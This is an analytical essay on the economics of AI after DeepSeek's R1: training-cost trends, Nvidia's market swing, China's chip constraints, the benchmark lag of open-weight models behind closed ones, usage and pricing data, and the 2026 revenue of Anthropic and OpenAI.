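Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by about 4 times a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He also judged V3 to be about 2 times weaker than the best American models, so an American lab could have reached V3's level for half the money. Together, these estimates mean that V3 would be on trend if it cost one eighth as much as the American models (4 × 2 = 8). If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost $5 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

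The result depends heavily on the inputs. A fourfold yearly decline is only 2.8-fold over nine months, which lowers the expected saving from 8 times to under 6. In 2020 Amodei's own team estimated the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times. At that rate, the expected saving over a full year is 3.4 times, and V3 looks well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reason to prefer the higher rate, because the older one ignored gains from hardware and engineering and he thought progress had sped up. Patel and colleagues also used 4 times a year.

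The factor of 2 is harder to defend, because V3 wasn't weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every test. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against Sonnet's 50.8%, but 90.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500, against Sonnet's 78.3%. Amodei conceded that a single number for a model's strength ignores a lot of detail.

Amodei also had good reason to present V3 as ordinary progress by a company with plenty of chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. Those controls would achieve little if a Chinese lab could match American models with very few chips.

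But even if V3 was exactly on trend, its savings were real. Costs fall fourfold a year only because people keep finding ways to cut them, and many of the people who did so this time worked at DeepSeek. Amodei himself credited the company with "genuine and impressive innovations". DeepSeek had pushed mixture of experts further than anyone before and found a way to shrink the key-value cache, the working memory that holds the text a model has already processed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%. They were less impressed by DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers in training, which leading American labs had done for some time.

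DeepSeek published its methods along with the weights, so everyone could use them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025 up to that September. This is close to the open exchange of ideas that Sernau had hoped Google would lead. But publishing the methods doesn't favour small developers in particular, because OpenAI and Google could read the same papers and use the same cost-saving methods on far more chips. Amodei expected them to spend the savings on better models.

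Amodei also argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. R1's $294,000 falls inside that range. He predicted that several companies could build good reasoning models for a while, until the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage of training too.

### Nvidia's fall and recovery

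Investors, by contrast, took R1 as a sign that the big American companies had ordered far too many chips, since a lab could apparently build a leading model for $6 million. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which wiped about $589 billion off its value. Investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of the AI leaders, including Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

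Amodei called the fall "baffling" because he expected AI companies to spend any savings on training stronger models. Patel and colleagues reported on 31 January that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand for Nvidia's chips and affected the prices of H100s and H200s.

Investors' fears about demand proved wrong. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. That is more than a billion dollars a day, about 200 times the notional cost of V3's final run. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which suggests that it expects the spending to continue. Free models are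 little threat to a chip company, since people still need chips to run them, and in the same filing Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the platform from which people had downloaded R1 millions of times.

Nvidia's share price recovered too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported that the company was close to that value by early October 2026. But share prices are weak evidence about technology. In November, Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in one day because Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), a report from Russian state media. That move was much bigger than the one in January 2025 and had nothing to do with the cost of training a model. Revenue is better evidence because it shows what customers bought.

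### The gap in computing power

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's chip fleet was only 2 to 3 times smaller than those of the major American labs. He expected export controls to widen the gap greatly with the next generation of data centres, and he didn't think China's own chips would compete with American ones any time soon. He thought the best of them, Huawei's Ascend series, were much less capable than Nvidia's leading chip, and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

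DeepSeek's founder complained about a shortage of advanced chips before R1, and the shortage has continued. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China.

DeepSeek has turned to Huawei instead. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had most of that text cached from earlier requests, which made them much easier to process. DeepSeek released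 the code and said it had proved in its own operations that domestic chips could run AI models to the highest standards, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

These statements are about running finished models. Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei chips had been used to further train a DeepSeek model, but added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The size of the models it can train would then depend largely on how many chips Huawei can make.

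## Capability, usage, prices and revenue since R1

Chinese labs have stayed within a few months of the best closed models despite the shortage of chips. We can therefore fairly test Sernau's last three predictions: that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable, that Meta would be the clear winner, and that open-source alternatives would eclipse OpenAI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

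*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. It uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

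| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

R1 looks unremarkable on this index, since Meta had come closer to the frontier six months earlier with Llama 3.1 405B. R1's 130-day lag dates back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI launched a preview version of o1. R1 therefore apparently scored no higher than the preview on this index, although DeepSeek had described R1 as on par with o1 itself.

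An open model's lag also grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

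The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The test was lenient, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical samples. A stricter test gave six months. The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

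SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the memo, got a more dramatic result. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that with each new era of language models, open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the era's first closed model. They divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. They tested each era's models on that era's benchmarks, because a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it.

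The trend rests on only two halvings across three eras. SemiAnalysis also measures something different from Epoch. Suppose a closed lab opens a new era in January and releases a much better model in April. An open model that matches the January model in May has caught up by SemiAnalysis's definition, but the closed lab still sells a better one. Catch-up times can therefore shrink while the gap to the newest closed model stays the same or grows.

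The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the method. Doubleword's *Prediction* measured the lag on 18 benchmarks and found that the average had stayed at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks and about seven on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

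All these measurements leave out models that labs have built but not released. Raschka warned that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch's table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased, with no score. Open developers also hold models back before release, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the public one. But customers can only use released models, so the public lag is the right one for judging whether they had a comparable free alternative.

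Open models haven't overtaken closed ones on any of these measures. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The open models that came close were larger than the ones Sernau had in mind. The best model that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the index.

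### Who uses open models

Cloutier and colleagues wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They gave no figures for this, and it is probably an exaggeration. SemiAnalysis itself had reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's models were raising demand for Nvidia's chips, so people were running them, though much of that use could have been people trying out a famous new chatbot. Cloutier and colleagues contrasted R1 with two models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they thought could do much of the coding and agentic work that Anthropic's customers pay for.

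The most detailed public data comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many competing models. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech used this data to study the market in 2025. Closed models processed nearly 80% of tokens, according to MIT Sloan. Yet open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, soon narrowed the gap, and cost 87% less to run.

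Closed models had an even larger share of revenue, at 96%, and cost about six times as much as comparable open models, according to Nagle in *Revealing the hidden economics of open models in the AI era*. The two figures are consistent. If closed models account for 80% of tokens at 6 units each and open models for the other 20% at 1 unit each, closed models receive 4.8 of every 5.0 units spent, or 96%.

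The most direct evidence against Sernau's third prediction is that most customers still paid for restricted models when they had the comparable alternative he described. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better. Customers may have found switching troublesome, trusted a familiar brand or not known about the alternatives. Or the closed models may have been better in ways that benchmarks miss.

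Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar discount in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, where open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. They also found frequent turnover among the leading models and their developers, which suggests that customers switch, but often from one closed model to another.

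Usage on OpenRouter shifted quickly from closed to open models in 2026. In April the blogger whoisnnamdi tried to explain, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, why open models had stayed at about 30% of tokens. By June their share was 69.1%, according to the investor Tunguz, who counted only models that he could classify as open or closed. In August DeepSeek overtook Google in requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens that month had open weights, Mozilla reports, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

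But if closed models still cost six times as much per token, the 30.9% of tokens they had left in June would account for about 73% of spending.

OpenRouter's data also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude by subscription, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. Its users are developers who want to compare models and switch easily, so they probably react to prices faster than a large company would. Traffic outside OpenRouter has grown too. Fireworks, which hosts open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI had reported for its paid developer interface at the end of March, though OpenAI's may have grown a lot by August.

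Outside OpenRouter, a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. These figures imply that everyone in the sample used at least one, so they describe developers who had already adopted AI. The survey also counts a developer who tried an open model on a side project the same as one whose company spends millions on Claude. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, has an interest in the success of open models, but it reported that they were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning use in a real product. Mozilla blames this on poor tools for running them, and only 17% of developers complained that the models weren't good enough.

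### Falling prices and rising revenue

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class now costs about 60 times less than it did 45 months earlier, which is roughly a threefold fall every year. GPT-4 had been out for less than 42 months, but the yearly rate would be similar over either period. Open models don't always get cheaper. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first list-price increase for an open model in Mozilla's data.

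The closed labs' revenue has grown enormously since R1. If cheap models had made closed ones unsellable, it should have fallen or at least stalled.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth from a year earlier | about 12-fold | almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

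Anthropic includes all the sales it makes through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). This makes Anthropic look somewhat larger by comparison.

Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In its filing, it attributed the loss mostly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, and it spent more than two dollars for every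 dollar it earned.

Revenue on this scale shows that customers want the product, but a moat has to protect profits from competitors. A company can grow quickly without one if the whole market is growing or if it sells below cost. OpenAI's revenue, for example, nearly tripled in a year, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter, and OpenAI recovered partly through what Bloomberg described as aggressive price cuts. The evidence of a moat is better for Anthropic, whose established customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. But Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026, and a year of fast growth is weak evidence of the durability Buffett had in mind.

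### Can open models hold down prices without winning customers?

Open models could damage the closed labs even if nobody switched to them. Suppose an open model does a job for $1, and a closed model does it better, which is worth an extra $3 to the customer. The closed lab can charge up to $4 before the customer prefers the open model. If the open model improves until the difference is worth only $1, the closed lab can charge only up to $2 without losing the customer.

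Liao argues that cheap open models keep raising the standard of what is good enough, so closed companies have to keep finding new ways to justify their higher prices. Liao uses average prices from Nagle and Yue's study, which were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Cloutier and colleagues described the fear that models would become a commodity and closed labs would lose their margins, but they thought the outlook for those labs was better than it first appeared.

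Prices appear to be under pressure. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, possibly because competitors cut their prices. That is only about 3.5% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, and some of it was due to competition from OpenAI, not necessarily from open models. Nagle and Yue's data also suggest that open models did little to limit the prices of closed models in 2025, when customers paid six times as much for closed models despite comparable alternatives.

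Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks customers pay for the best model and will keep doing so. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, he compares the choice to buying an iPhone when a cheaper Android phone would do, and argues that better performance is worth even more at work. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a closed model $6 and an open one $1, the closed model only has to make the programmer 5% more productive than the open one would to cover the difference. Lambert expects OpenAI and Anthropic to end up in an oligopoly like today's cloud-computing market.

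Anthropic's third quarter fits this view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the company's slower growth to a period when its models were less impressive in practice than its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was strong. If he is right, customers pay for better models but start to look elsewhere within months of a lab falling behind.

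PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Anthropic's moat comes from how deeply companies have built Claude Code, its programming tool, into their systems. It puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, but argues that replacing the model would not dislodge Claude Code. This is plausible for large companies with strict rules about software, but harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter. In any case, it describes an advantage in products, which Sernau's argument about models hardly addressed.

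### What Meta and OpenAI did with their weights

Meta, which Sernau had predicted would win, did well at first. Cloutier and colleagues call Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, and in 2024 Llama 3.1 came within 71 days of it. Chinese developers then took over the field Meta had opened up. Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026) that without two American releases that week, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one.

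Meta had meanwhile stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. In August Meta returned to open weights with a new model and promised more, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). On 12 October it launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Lambert ranked them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta would not say whether it would ever release their weights, though its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was "still committed to open source", according to Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

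Three days later Meta released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Wang called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), but Lambert placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Muse Spark Open led American open-weight models for less than seven weeks, since Raschka's figures put Amazon's Ergo first from 1 December. Its licence is far more restrictive than R1's. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta.

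Meta may yet be one of several winners, though not for the reason Sernau expected, which was that volunteers would improve Llama. Fried attributes Meta's return to the frontier to heavy spending on researchers and computing power, and Meta trained the Wonder models in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Google's approach is now close to what Sernau recommended. It publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps its larger Gemini models closed.

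OpenAI similarly released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed product two days later. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, slightly below the 142.2 of an updated R1 that DeepSeek had released in May. Sernau had predicted that open-source alternatives would eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance, and it is hard to say whether releasing one weaker open model counts as a change. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude without releasing the weights, did overtake OpenAI in quarterly revenue.
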